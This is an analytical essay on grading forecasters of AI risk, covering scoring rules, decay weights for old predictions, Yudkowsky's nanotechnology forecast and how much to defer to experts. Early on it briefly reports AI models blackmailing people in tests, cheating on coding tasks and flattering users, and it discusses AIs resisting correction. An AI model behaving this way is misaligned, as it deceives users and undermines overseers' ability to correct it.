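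A better reply is that the underlying theory has consequences people can check today. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month, but may not be able to say what colour it is. Critics can reasonably ask the same of a theory about AI, as long as they ask for predictions that follow from the theory, not arbitrary details such as next year's benchmark scores.

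Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in practice. Their supplement lists six sets of cases they think fit their theory that AI develops "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks distinctly human. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly.

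It can be consistent to count bad behaviour as strong evidence for a theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. Suppose the alien-drives theory implies serious misbehaviour in 3% of tests and a rival theory implies 1%. Each case of misbehaviour then triples the odds in favour of alien drives (0.03/0.01), while each clean test lowers them by only about 2% (0.97/0.99), so it takes 54 clean tests to cancel one bad case. A scorer therefore needs to know how many tests people ran, not just which incidents occurred, and both sides need to have said in advance how much misbehaviour they expected. If Yudkowsky and Soares hold that no amount of good behaviour could count against their theory, then bad behaviour cannot support it either.

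Another LessWrong commenter argued that people who expect doom have made plenty of falsifiable predictions that distinguish them from most people, who doubted that AGI was possible in their lifetimes or expected passive tools instead of agents, but none that distinguish them from someone who also expected agents but no catastrophe. This seems right, and relative scores reflect it. Yudkowsky can earn credit against those who dismissed AGI, but that credit is very little evidence about whether AGI will kill everyone.

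The two sides also disagree about whether a useful test can come before it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after, and argue that safety methods must work on the first attempt after the change. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between, in which an AI would be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. If such stages occur, they offer a fair test, because each side could predict now how often an AI at that level would resist correction and whether fixes that worked on weaker models would still work.

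### What "they will update" predicts

Some remarks are hard to refute because almost any outcome fits them. One example is Yudkowsky's 2022 comment about Metaculus, which he later counted as a successful prediction that its users would move their estimate for AGI. To show how easily such a prediction could come true, artifex made two forecasts about the same community estimate for the next three years. He gave an 80% chance that it would shorten by at least five years at some point, and an 85% chance that it would lengthen by at least five years. Both happened, for Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.02.

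The forecasts do not contradict each other, because an estimate can move both ways in three years. Together they imply at least a 65% chance that both moves would occur (0.80 + 0.85 − 1). Saying only "they will update" therefore amounts to predicting that the estimate will be volatile, which anyone who had watched it already knew. Even "they will shorten it by five years at some point" deserves little credit, because a person who was certain of it would have outscored artifex by only log₂(1/0.80) ≈ 0.32 bits, and Yudkowsky stated no probability.

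His underlying accusation, in posts quoted in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, was that other people were updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had anticipated six years earlier. A well-reasoned estimate should move when news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average. If Metaculus users kept moving their date closer, they were making a systematic mistake that a better forecaster could have exploited.

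Testing this requires a direction, a size and a fixed date, such as "on 1 April 2025 the estimate will be at least five years earlier than today". Without the fixed date, a brief dip counts as success. The estimate moved both ways after July 2022, so a prediction that it would shorten "at some point" was right, even though the last figure given in the thread was about 20 months later than at the start. These figures leave out the sharp drop in the spring of 2022, so they don't settle whether Yudkowsky was right about the longer trend.

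### Tetlock's list of defences

Forecasters can also make a clear prediction unfalsifiable after it fails. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* catalogues the ways political experts do this. The right-hand column lists possible responses for a scorer of AI predictions.

| Defence | Response |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the prediction did not hold | Check whether the forecaster stated them beforehand |
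| An outside shock interfered | Accept this only if the forecast excluded such shocks |
| It almost happened | Record a miss, and look equally hard for hits that almost failed |
| Only the timing was off | Grade the date separately |
| Such things are impossible to predict | Ask why the forecaster sounded confident |
| It was the right mistake to make | Treat this as a defence of the advice, not of the forecast |
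| Something unlikely happened to occur | Check how often this forecaster's unlikely events occur |

Any of these defences can be true in a particular case, but Tetlock found that experts used them selectively. Experts whose forecasts had failed found the defences more convincing than did those whose forecasts had succeeded, although luck and near misses should affect both groups. The experts who used the defences most also changed their minds least. This pattern was more common among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explain events through one big idea, than among "foxes", who draw on many. Tetlock studied political forecasts, so the size of the effect may differ for AI, but it seems likely to occur there too, because many people in the field have built careers on one large theory.

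### Rules for claims without a score

How a scorer treats unscored claims can noticeably change the result. Armstrong's volunteers gave 531 ratings to Kurzweil's predictions in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues report that 228 of these ratings were true or weakly true and 58 were impossible to classify. The success rate is 48% if the scorer excludes those 58, 43% if the scorer counts them as misses and 54% if the scorer counts them as hits. The gap could be much wider for writers on AI risk, whose main claims are often conditional or about extinction.

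The following rules keep such claims visible without letting them distort the score:

1. Before looking up any outcomes, write down what would satisfy each condition and what would count against each claim by the scoring date.
2. Never count an unscorable claim as a hit or a miss. Counting it as a miss would punish people for stating their assumptions, and counting it as a hit would reward vagueness.
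3. Report the unscorable share next to the hit rate. A rate of 60% means much less if it covers 20 of a person's 200 claims than if it covers 20 of 25.
4. Give the reason in each case: the condition has not come true, people dispute whether it has, the claim is not yet due, or nothing could count against it in time. Only the last is a fault in the claim itself.
5. List claims that can only succeed, such as "AI can do X", separately from those that could also have failed.
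6. If a theory's main prediction is untestable for now, ask its author and a critic to name an earlier observation on which they disagree, with a probability from each.
7. Set a date for looking at the unscored claims again, and keep the original wording of both the claim and its condition until then.

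## Weighting early, revised and recent predictions

Even a prediction with a clear date and outcome may reveal little about its author today if the author has changed since. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky forecast transformative nanotechnology by 2010. He was in his early forties when Garfinkel cited the forecast against him. A scorer has to decide how much a miss that old should count, and whether it matters that Yudkowsky later disowned his early work.

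### The argument over the nanotechnology forecast

Habryka thought the forecast should count for almost nothing. He compared Garfinkel's use of it to digging up somebody's old school essays, and listed some of his own high school beliefs, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Yudkowsky asks visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Habryka also objected that the two clear misses Garfinkel cited both dated from when Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens, and that AI safety researchers still disagree about the later examples.

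In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel kept the nanotechnology forecast mainly because it resembled Yudkowsky's current claim about AI. Both times, Yudkowsky thought a new technology was much more likely to kill everyone soon than most people did. He had also thought hard about nanotechnology, and it is unclear when he gave up the belief. Garfinkel added that he knows many people in their early twenties and expects how they think now to predict how they will think later. In the comments, he rejected the comparison with school essays, because few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it.

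Garfinkel and Habryka also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had admitted. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI. He criticises his plans to build AGI for neglecting that danger, but not for expecting success so soon. Habryka replied with a passage from a later dialogue, in which Yudkowsky discusses "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected "nanowar, before 2015". Yudkowsky says there that almost nobody attached probability distributions to forecasts in 1999, and that the young man was at least plainly wrong in a way he could notice. Habryka read this as a straightforward admission. Yudkowsky does admit the error in the passage, but he does not explain why he expected nanotechnology so early or how he has since changed the way he sets dates.

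Garfinkel seems right that the forecast belongs in the record. Disowning an opinion is a good reason not to attribute it to the author today, but the prediction still failed. Garfinkel also quotes a 2005 text in which Yudkowsky, by then in his mid-twenties, was still planning for a few brilliant people to build AGI using his own theory. This shows that his confidence in a very small team outlasted the period he disowned, though the text doesn't count as another failed forecast because it gives no date for success.

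A better argument for giving the forecast less weight is that Yudkowsky's later errors were not all in the same direction. A defender who had worked at MIRI accepted the nanotechnology date as evidence that Yudkowsky may expect technologies too early, but suspected that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky would have given later dates for advanced AI than other people who worried about it. Yudkowsky had also expected computers to take longer to master Go than the researcher Carl Shulman expected. The comparison of AI dates is only a recollection, but a scorer could check it against texts from those years.

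### Weights that fall with age

Instead of keeping or discarding an old prediction, a scorer can give it a smaller weight:

Weight = 2^(−age/half-life)

The half-life is the number of years after which a prediction counts half as much. A prediction's age is the time since the person made it, not since it failed, because the weight should reflect how much the person may have changed.

Suppose somebody in 2022 is judging a forecaster with two misses, from 1999 and 2001, and two hits, from 2016 and 2021. The misses have the dates of Garfinkel's two clear examples, and the hits are invented. The weighted hit share is the total weight of the hits divided by the total weight of all four predictions:

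| Half-life | 1999 miss | 2001 miss | 2016 hit | 2021 hit | Weighted hit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 years | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 66% |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 78% |
| 5 years | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 93% |

Ignoring everything before 2003 would give 100%. The same four predictions can therefore make the forecaster look mediocre or superb, depending on how the scorer weights them. A scorer should choose the half-life before grading anything, use it for every forecaster and report the unweighted share as well.

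A short half-life also bases the score on very little evidence. With a half-life of five years, the 2021 hit supplies 62% of the total weight. If it had been a miss, the weighted share of hits would have been 31% instead of 93%.

Weighting by age also penalizes long-range forecasts, because they are old by the time anyone can grade them. A twenty-year forecast has a weight of 0.50 when it comes due if the half-life is 20 years, but only 0.06 if it is 5 years. For a one-year forecast, the weights are 0.97 and 0.87. Strong decay therefore turns a record into a test of short-range forecasting, although most readers want to know whether the person can forecast decades ahead. To avoid this, a scorer can group predictions by time horizon and apply the weights only within each group.

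### Weights for similarity

Garfinkel's main argument was about likeness, which needs a weight of its own. A scorer can multiply the two:

Total weight = 2^(−age/half-life) × similarity

Similarity runs from 0, for a prediction with no bearing on the current question, to 1, for one that tests the same kind of judgement. If the question is whether to believe the forecaster's warning that AI will soon cause extinction, a scorer might give both misses a similarity of 1, and the two hits 0.5 because they concerned next year's AI products. The weighted hit share then falls from 66% to 49% with a 20-year half-life, and from 93% to 87% with a 5-year one. If the question is about next year's AI products, the scorer could reverse the similarities, which raises the share to 79% with a 20-year half-life. Whether a forecaster's record is good can therefore depend on the question being asked.

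There is some evidence that skill carries over only partly between subjects. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialties. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that experts' scores in the two areas had a correlation of 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. These figures support setting the similarity for other subjects between 0 and 1, but they don't translate directly into a weight.

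The nanotechnology forecast shows how much room for choice there is in judging similarity. Like the warning about AI, it is dramatic and confident and has a short deadline, but predicting molecular machines takes knowledge of chemistry and engineering that has little to do with AI. Critics will stress the similarities, and defenders the difference in subject. As with charitable and literal readings, the fairest way is for one person from each side to rate how similar each prediction is to the warning before anyone looks up the outcomes. They should rate hits and misses on the same scale, so that an unrelated hit does not count in full while an unrelated miss counts for little.

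### How long forecasting skill lasts

Whether old predictions deserve any weight depends on whether forecasting skill lasts. The best evidence comes from tournaments in which many people answer the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock, ran one over four years for the American intelligence agencies. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, and afterward the team invited the top 2% of forecasters to become superforecasters.

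*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these forecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had reached the top by luck, most should have fallen back towards the average the year after. But the project had also placed them in elite teams, so their later scores reflect teamwork as well as their own ability.

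Atanasov and Himmelstein collect figures for ordinary participants. Some come from *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a study of a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

| Comparison of the same people's accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, two random halves of each person's questions (515 people) | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank in seasons 2 and 3, stated probabilities | 0.37 |
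| Good Judgment Project, rank in seasons 3 and 4, stated probabilities | 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank in seasons 2 and 3, market earnings | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment Project, rank in seasons 3 and 4, market earnings | 0.18 |
| Hybrid competition 2018, earlier and later questions (326 volunteers) | 0.36 |
| Hybrid competition 2019, earlier and later questions (547 paid participants) | 0.54 |

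All of these correlations are positive, so good forecasters do tend to remain good. The drop from 0.75 to about 0.4 is weak evidence that skill fades within a year, because the 2018 correlation was just as low in a tournament that lasted only about eight months. Participants in 2018 answered an average of 14 questions each, compared with 55 in 2019, when the correlation was higher. With only 14 questions, luck alone can reorder the ranking. The comparisons also use different measures of accuracy, so nobody can calculate a half-life of skill from them.

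Two clear misses are a weak basis for judging someone's skill, whatever the half-life. In the comparison of random halves, each half contained about 21 questions per person. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.75 from 21 or 22 questions implies about 0.12 for a single question, 0.22 for two and 0.36 for four. This assumes that all the questions are equally informative. A bold claim on which somebody founded an organisation may well be more informative than a typical tournament question, but two such claims would still be weak evidence.

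The same research suggests that being twenty does not by itself make a forecaster much worse, which weakens the excuse of youth. Among the 326 volunteers of 2018, whose average age was 44, the correlation between age and accuracy was between −0.05 and −0.10, so older people did no better and perhaps slightly worse. But the study compared people of different ages and didn't follow anyone from twenty to forty.

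Inexperience may be a better excuse. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied predictions on Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, and found that overconfidence was very common among newer or less dedicated users. Some of the difference may arise because poor forecasters give up. Still, the finding supports giving somewhat less weight to Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 and 2001, when he had little practice at forecasting, especially if the charge against him is overconfidence.

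### From months to decades

Tournament questions cover much shorter periods than the important predictions about AI. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 110 days, and those in the 2018 competition for 68 days. Tournament forecasters could also learn from quick feedback, which people predicting events decades ahead do not get. Rethink Priorities found few public records of scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead.

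In Tetlock's earlier study, the correlation between experts' scores on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Someone who does well on short-term questions is therefore more likely to do well on long-term ones, but many people's rankings will differ between the two. These correlations may not hold for predictions about superintelligence, which has no precedents, because Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics and economics, where there are many similar past cases.

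None of these correlations compares people's accuracy with their own accuracy twenty years later. They give a reason to count predictions from the last few years, but they don't show whether a miss from 1999 should have a weight of 0.45 or 0.04 in 2022. Until somebody follows the same forecasters for decades, a half-life of 10 to 20 years seems a reasonable guess, because it still counts old long-range predictions while allowing for how people change between twenty and forty.

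### When a change of mind earns credit

Forecasters who never change their minds are usually ignoring evidence. Atanasov (2021) describes a study of how people in the Good Judgment Project revised their forecasts, using more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report the results for 515 of these people. Those who revised more often tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), and those who revised in larger steps tended to make bigger ones (0.45). The researchers measured revision habits on one set of questions and errors on another to make the test fair.

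That pattern suits questions on which news arrives steadily over a few months, but it is a poor standard for judging a change of theory, which may have to happen all at once. For example, it isn't obvious that Yudkowsky would have been wiser to change his mind gradually when he stopped believing that he should build superintelligence as fast as possible and started worrying about its goals.

For changes of this kind, the explanation matters more than the size of the change. Karnofsky had been fairly dismissive of AI risk in public. After changing his mind, he published an analysis of why he had been dismissive and what he had learned. Garfinkel considered this positive evidence about Karnofsky's future judgement. That seems right, because Karnofsky identified his old position and gave readers a way to check whether he would repeat the mistake. He deserves credit for how he handled the error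 even if his new view turns out to be wrong. A person should get somewhat less credit if their colleagues are moving the same way, since it is easy to agree with colleagues.

Luu found a similar difference among futurists. The more accurate ones tended to have a record of learning from their mistakes, while the poor predictors did not seriously review their past errors and often used a few apparent successes to promote their next predictions. This evidence is only suggestive because of how Luu chose the more accurate group.

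A scorer can give credit for a good revision without deleting the original miss. The scorer keeps the old prediction's grade and records the new prediction as a separate claim with its own date. If the forecaster has explained the error and avoided it in later predictions, the scorer can reduce the weight of the old miss, perhaps by half. A general statement such as "I no longer hold my old opinions" should not qualify for this reduction, because it doesn't identify a specific mistake to check for in later work.

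### Dates that keep moving

Some revised predictions hide the failure of earlier ones. In 2001 Kurzweil expected unbounded life expectancy by 2011, but by 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, so the remaining wait had grown from 10 years to 13. Someone who read only the 2016 version would have seen a confident forecast and no sign that the earlier one had failed.

A moving date is not always suspicious. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance each year. The median wait is then:

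ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years

If the event does not happen, the median wait next year is still 13.5 years, so the expected date moves back one year per year even though the forecaster has not changed their mind. This defence doesn't work for Kurzweil, because he derived his date from a trend in life expectancy that he thought was speeding up and should therefore have expected the wait to shrink. If a date moves back by more than one year per year, the forecaster has also become less optimistic about the pace and should tell readers why.

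According to Luu, Kurzweil kept using the same method after most of his checkable predictions had failed. A scorer should therefore count the forecast for 2011 as a miss and list the one for 2029 as open. If Kurzweil moves the date again, the scorer should still wait until after 2029 to record a second miss, and should note that the two misses are not independent because they come from the same method.

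### Heinlein's reviews of his own predictions

Heinlein made a set of predictions in 1950 and returned to them in 1965 and 1980, so readers can compare his original expectations with his views 15 and 30 years later. His remark about the continental radar net comes from the 1980 review. One LessWrong user thought that most of the predictions about technology had overshot, and suspected that Heinlein, who was trained as an engineer, had expected too much from the field he knew best.

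Heinlein's reviews also show why a scorer must keep the versions separate. By 1965 people had already flown in space, so anything he wrote that year about whether spaceflight was possible deserves no credit as a forecast. A 1965 claim about the year 2000 does deserve a grade, but it looked 35 years ahead instead of 50 and drew on 15 more years of evidence. It should therefore be easier to get right, and a scorer should compare it with what other people expected in 1965. *AI 2027* similarly kept its original scenario available for grading when it published new dates.

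### First, last or every statement

When somebody has made several forecasts of the same event, a scorer can grade the first, the last, or all of them in proportion to how long the person held each one. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that an AI will pass a certain test by the end of 2025. The forecast is 10% from the start of 2015, 30% from the start of 2020 and 80% from the start of 2024. The person therefore holds the three forecasts for five, four and two years. If the AI passes at the very end of 2025, the average Brier score over the whole period is:

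(5 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.04)/11 ≈ 0.55

| What the scorer grades | Brier score if the AI passes | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Last statement | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Every statement, for as long as the person held it | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Grading only a person's first prediction measures early foresight but ignores what the person learned later. Grading only the last one rewards learning, but also rewards waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. Grading every prediction, weighted by how long it stood, gives a good revision more credit the earlier it comes, and repeating a claim in ten interviews doesn't change the score. The Good Judgment Project scored people this way, carrying each forecast forward daily until the person changed it.

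In the project's data, first and last forecasts seem to measure somewhat different things. Forecasters' accuracy on one random half of the questions correlated with their accuracy on the other half at 0.68 for first forecasts and 0.83 for last ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein think accuracy may be more consistent for last forecasts because it reflects how much effort people put into updating, which is a stable habit. For a writer whose main claim looks decades ahead, the first forecast is probably closer to what readers want to know, though it is a noisier measure.

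Essayists seldom announce when they abandon a belief, which makes the full method harder to apply. Suppose readers infer an 80% probability from Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. If he held it from the start of 1999 to the end of 2010, his average Brier score is 0.64. If he gave it up at the start of 2003, he held it for only four of the 12 years. For days before a participant's first forecast, the Good Judgment Project filled in the median score of the other participants, and a scorer could fill the remaining eight years similarly. If informed people gave such nanotechnology a 5% chance, his average would be:

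(4 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.0025)/12 ≈ 0.22

The threefold difference depends entirely on when he stopped believing the forecast, which nobody has established. Accepting a date that the author recalls years later would be too generous. A better rule is to assume that a person held a view until they published something that contradicts it, and to report the score of the first statement next to the average.

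## From a record to a degree of deference

Even after carefully scoring a forecaster's record, a reader still has to choose a deference weight, which is how much influence to give the forecaster's views over the reader's own beliefs or actions. The simplest way to apply the weight is to take a weighted average. Suppose a reader thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 5%, and takes Yudkowsky's estimate to be 99%. If the reader gives Yudkowsky a weight of 10%, the new estimate is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 14%. With a weight of 30%, it is 33%. Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah disagreed in 2022 about how a track record should affect this weight, and about whether readers should average probabilities at all.

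### Garfinkel's case for equal weight

Garfinkel's argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* and his later comments has five steps:

1. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. Both are reasons to give his estimates extra weight.
2. At each stage of his career he made a dramatic prediction about technology that either failed or now looks overconfident.
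3. He has not visibly learned from these mistakes.
4. The reasons against him at least balance the reasons for him.
5. Readers should therefore give his risk estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

Garfinkel admitted that he had done little to show that the two sides balance. If being a pioneer doubles the weight a person deserves, the misses have to halve it for the two to balance, and nobody has measured either effect. Equal weight is therefore a rule of thumb and does not follow from the record.

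Garfinkel would defer somewhat more to pioneers if everything else were equal, because they have had more time to think. But they may be attached to their own theory, and they may have been early only because they were too easily convinced. Somebody who starts out dismissive and later changes their mind has at least shown an open mind. To separate reliability from influence, Garfinkel imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would be just as reliable.

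In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He thought this was still far from ideal, because some of them deserve more weight than others and the group may lean towards high estimates. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to study it.

### Ngo's case for correcting the numbers

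Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but drew a different conclusion:

1. A few people produce most of the important ideas in a new field, and readers underestimate how few.
2. There are far too many possible ideas to examine, so the main benefit of deferring to someone is learning which ones to take seriously.
3. Overconfidence is common even among experts who understand their field very well. Some of it is only apparent, because some people state their own view and others a view already adjusted for disagreement.
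4. Readers can correct for overconfidence by lowering the expert's probabilities.
5. They should do so, and then give the corrected worldview substantial weight. Ngo's example was about 30%.

Garfinkel replied that his readers had already decided to take AI risk seriously, and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. That seems right for his audience, but it is less persuasive for someone choosing what to research, who may get more from a new idea than from a better estimate.

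Halving an expert's 90% probability is a useful correction if the expert has found the right considerations but is too sure of them. If the expert's underlying theory is wrong, 45% may still be far too high.

### Ngo's calculation

Ngo used a worked example to argue that the exact correction matters little. Shah had asked whether an organisation should exist to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, and how large its budget should be. Ngo assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are correct. He supposed that Yudkowsky gives these claims a 90% probability, and that Ngo himself and every other safety researcher give them 10%.

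A reader who ignores Yudkowsky values the organisation at 0.1, and one who defers to him completely values it at 0.9, a ninefold difference. Ngo proposed halving Yudkowsky's probability and giving the result a weight of 30%:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

This is about twice the value without deference. Ngo considered a factor of two negligible for grants in a field as uncertain as AI alignment, since it would rarely reverse a decision to fund.

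He also held that a factor of two in the deference weight could matter a lot, while a factor of two in Yudkowsky's confidence would not. His own formula doesn't support that distinction, because when a reader averages probabilities, halving the weight on someone's number has nearly the same effect as halving the number. Leaving the 90% alone and halving the weight gives 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22, which is close to the result of halving the 90%.

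Shah's more basic objection was that the formula cannot produce a large difference. Nobody's probability can exceed 100%, so an action that a critic gives a 10% chance of being worthwhile can never look more than ten times better to anybody else. He compared it to choosing between a deworming programme and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. If one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming are right and another is 50% sure, the formula makes deworming only 1.4 times as valuable to the first person. But a donor needs to know how much good each programme does per dollar, and that can differ enormously.

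### Shah's counterexamples

Shah defended the use of track records on practical grounds:

1. Funders and people who introduce newcomers to the field have to make decisions now.
2. The weight they give each expert changes those decisions.
3. Stated beliefs are the easiest evidence to assess when choosing the weights.
4. Evidence about an expert's past beliefs is therefore useful, alongside other evidence.

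Shah said that if he had no expertise of his own, he would be inclined to give Yudkowsky's worldview significant weight without correcting it first, so he was not endorsing Garfinkel's verdict.

He gave several decisions on which he thought he and Yudkowsky were much more than a factor of two apart:

- **Reading for newcomers.** Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping somebody become an effective researcher. Shah would give it more than 50%, at least a fiftyfold difference.
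- **Yudkowsky's health.** Shah guessed that Yudkowsky believed he could reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field could manage at most 0.01 points. That would make his health 1,000 times as important as everyone else's work. Shah thought it 10 to 100 times less important, so they differed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
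- **Pandemics.** Preventing them would be almost pointless at the 99.99% risk from AI that Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, but not at Shah's own figure of under 50%.

The 10-point figure and the 99.99% were both second-hand. Ngo found the claim about health implausibly large and guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate of doom was around 95%.

These differences between two people can shrink a lot for a reader who gives weight to both estimates. Suppose a reader gives 30% weight to Yudkowsky's risk estimate of 99.99% and 70% to an estimate of 50%. The chance that humanity survives AI is then 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 35%, so pandemic work keeps 70% of the value it has at a 50% risk. Replacing 99.99% with 95% raises the chance of survival only to 36.5%. Ngo is right about this decision, because Yudkowsky's exact confidence hardly affects it.

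The health example comes out differently. Suppose Shah thinks the rest of the field could reduce existential risk by 5 percentage points (an invented figure) and the organisation by a tenth as much. These are the weighted averages of his figures and the ones he attributed to Yudkowsky:

| Weight on Yudkowsky | Organisation | Rest of the field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 points | 5.00 points | 0.10 |
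| 15% | 1.93 points | 4.25 points | 0.45 |
| 30% | 3.35 points | 3.50 points | 0.96 |

At a weight of 30%, the organisation looks almost as valuable as everybody else's work combined, and halving the weight roughly halves the ratio. The two examples differ because an expert who thinks an action is worthless can lower its estimated value only by their own share, while one who thinks it is enormously valuable can raise it by far more. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when an expert makes very large claims for a particular project, and a reader should correct those claims before averaging.

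### Dividing resources between worldviews

Ngo then explained that he wanted readers to work out what each worldview recommends and find a compromise between the plans, instead of averaging estimates. Shah restated this as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources among their recommendations in proportion to the weights. He thought this approach was reasonable and agreed that most of his calculations did not apply to it.

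But the weights still matter, because lowering one from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources. Ngo answered that each worldview would trade influence over decisions it cared little about for influence over those it considered crucial, so the change would look smaller from outside. Shah thought all the worldviews would want money and time, and bargaining cannot create more of either. In his example, a community sends 10% of its newcomers to train at MIRI. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight would raise that to 20%, and twice as many people would end up working on MIRI's research.

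Shah makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Ngo's point that alignment researchers did not know how to use more funding was fair in 2022, but he accepted that reallocating people would make a big difference.

### Scoring advice in place of beliefs

In a later essay, Ngo turned this into a general theory. He objected to combining probabilities from different worldviews because it loses the connections between each worldview's own answers. Suppose one adviser says that a student has a 90% chance of getting into a famous university and a 10% chance of being happy there. Another says 10% and 90%. Both put the chance that the student gets in and is happy there at 9%, so neither would recommend much effort on the application. Averaging their answers to each question separately gives 50% and 50%, which implies a 25% chance, much higher than either adviser's estimate.

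Averaging the advisers' final answers would avoid this, as Ngo acknowledged. His further objection was that worldviews may value different things and have no common unit, and that one which claims astronomical stakes can outvote all the others. He proposed three steps:

1. Use the track record to estimate how useful each worldview's advice is.
2. Let each worldview identify the decisions it most wants to influence.
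3. Combine the advice into one strategy, much as parties in a parliament do.

On this view, a reader should ask how well things would have gone for someone who followed the forecaster's past recommendations. Accurate beliefs don't guarantee good advice. A person who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss the one or two opportunities that matter most. Ngo also imagined a version of Kurzweil who foresaw the importance of computing power but thought nobody could affect the future. This Kurzweil would have an excellent prediction record but no useful advice. A poorly calibrated belief may also do little harm, since someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 90%.

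Shah agreed that past advice would be the better signal if readers could evaluate it. He and Ngo gave rough marks out of ten to the kinds of evidence a reader might use:

| Evidence | Ease of assessment (Shah) | Link with future impact (Shah) | Link with future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for getting the direction right |
| A coherent worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
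| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | No mark |

Shah and Ngo disagreed most about coherence. Shah thought nearly all experts have coherent views, so coherence does little to distinguish them. Ngo answered that experts often lose coherence outside their specialty, for example when machine-learning researchers discuss AGI, and that coherent views are easier to refute from history. The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson favours Shah on the last point, because both men had well-developed theories and informed readers still disagree about which of them events have supported.

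Ngo thought past advice was not so hard to evaluate. The main result of Yudkowsky's advice was that people began technical work on alignment much earlier, which Ngo considered clearly good. Shah agreed that the overall effect was probably positive but saw several complications. Some machine-learning researchers had dismissed AI risk because Yudkowsky put them off. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and talks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell might have drawn people to the subject anyway. Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric may also have led researchers to work on the wrong problems.

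Ngo's standard doesn't necessarily help Yudkowsky either. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast came with a recommendation to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, which he later rejected. A scorer who grades advice should count that recommendation against him more heavily than a wrong date, but would also have to include his later advice to work on alignment, which has held up much better.

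Some advice is fairly easy to grade. Hinton told people to stop training radiologists, and one can estimate how many hospitals would have lacked radiologists if they had listened. Advice to an entire research field is much harder to grade, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Ngo conceded that readers would have less data on people's advice than on their predictions, and would mostly have to judge the advice by the predictions. He recommended giving more credit for being novel and right about the direction than for precise calibration. That is sensible, provided the scorer also counts the novel predictions that got the direction wrong.

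### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

All three positions assume that a person's record shows how far to trust their view of the distant future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best available test of whether accuracy on short-range questions shows this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The tournament included 172 questions in all, ranging from the next few years to the end of the century.

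The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups differed most about AI. They could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Some of the difference may come from who participated, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

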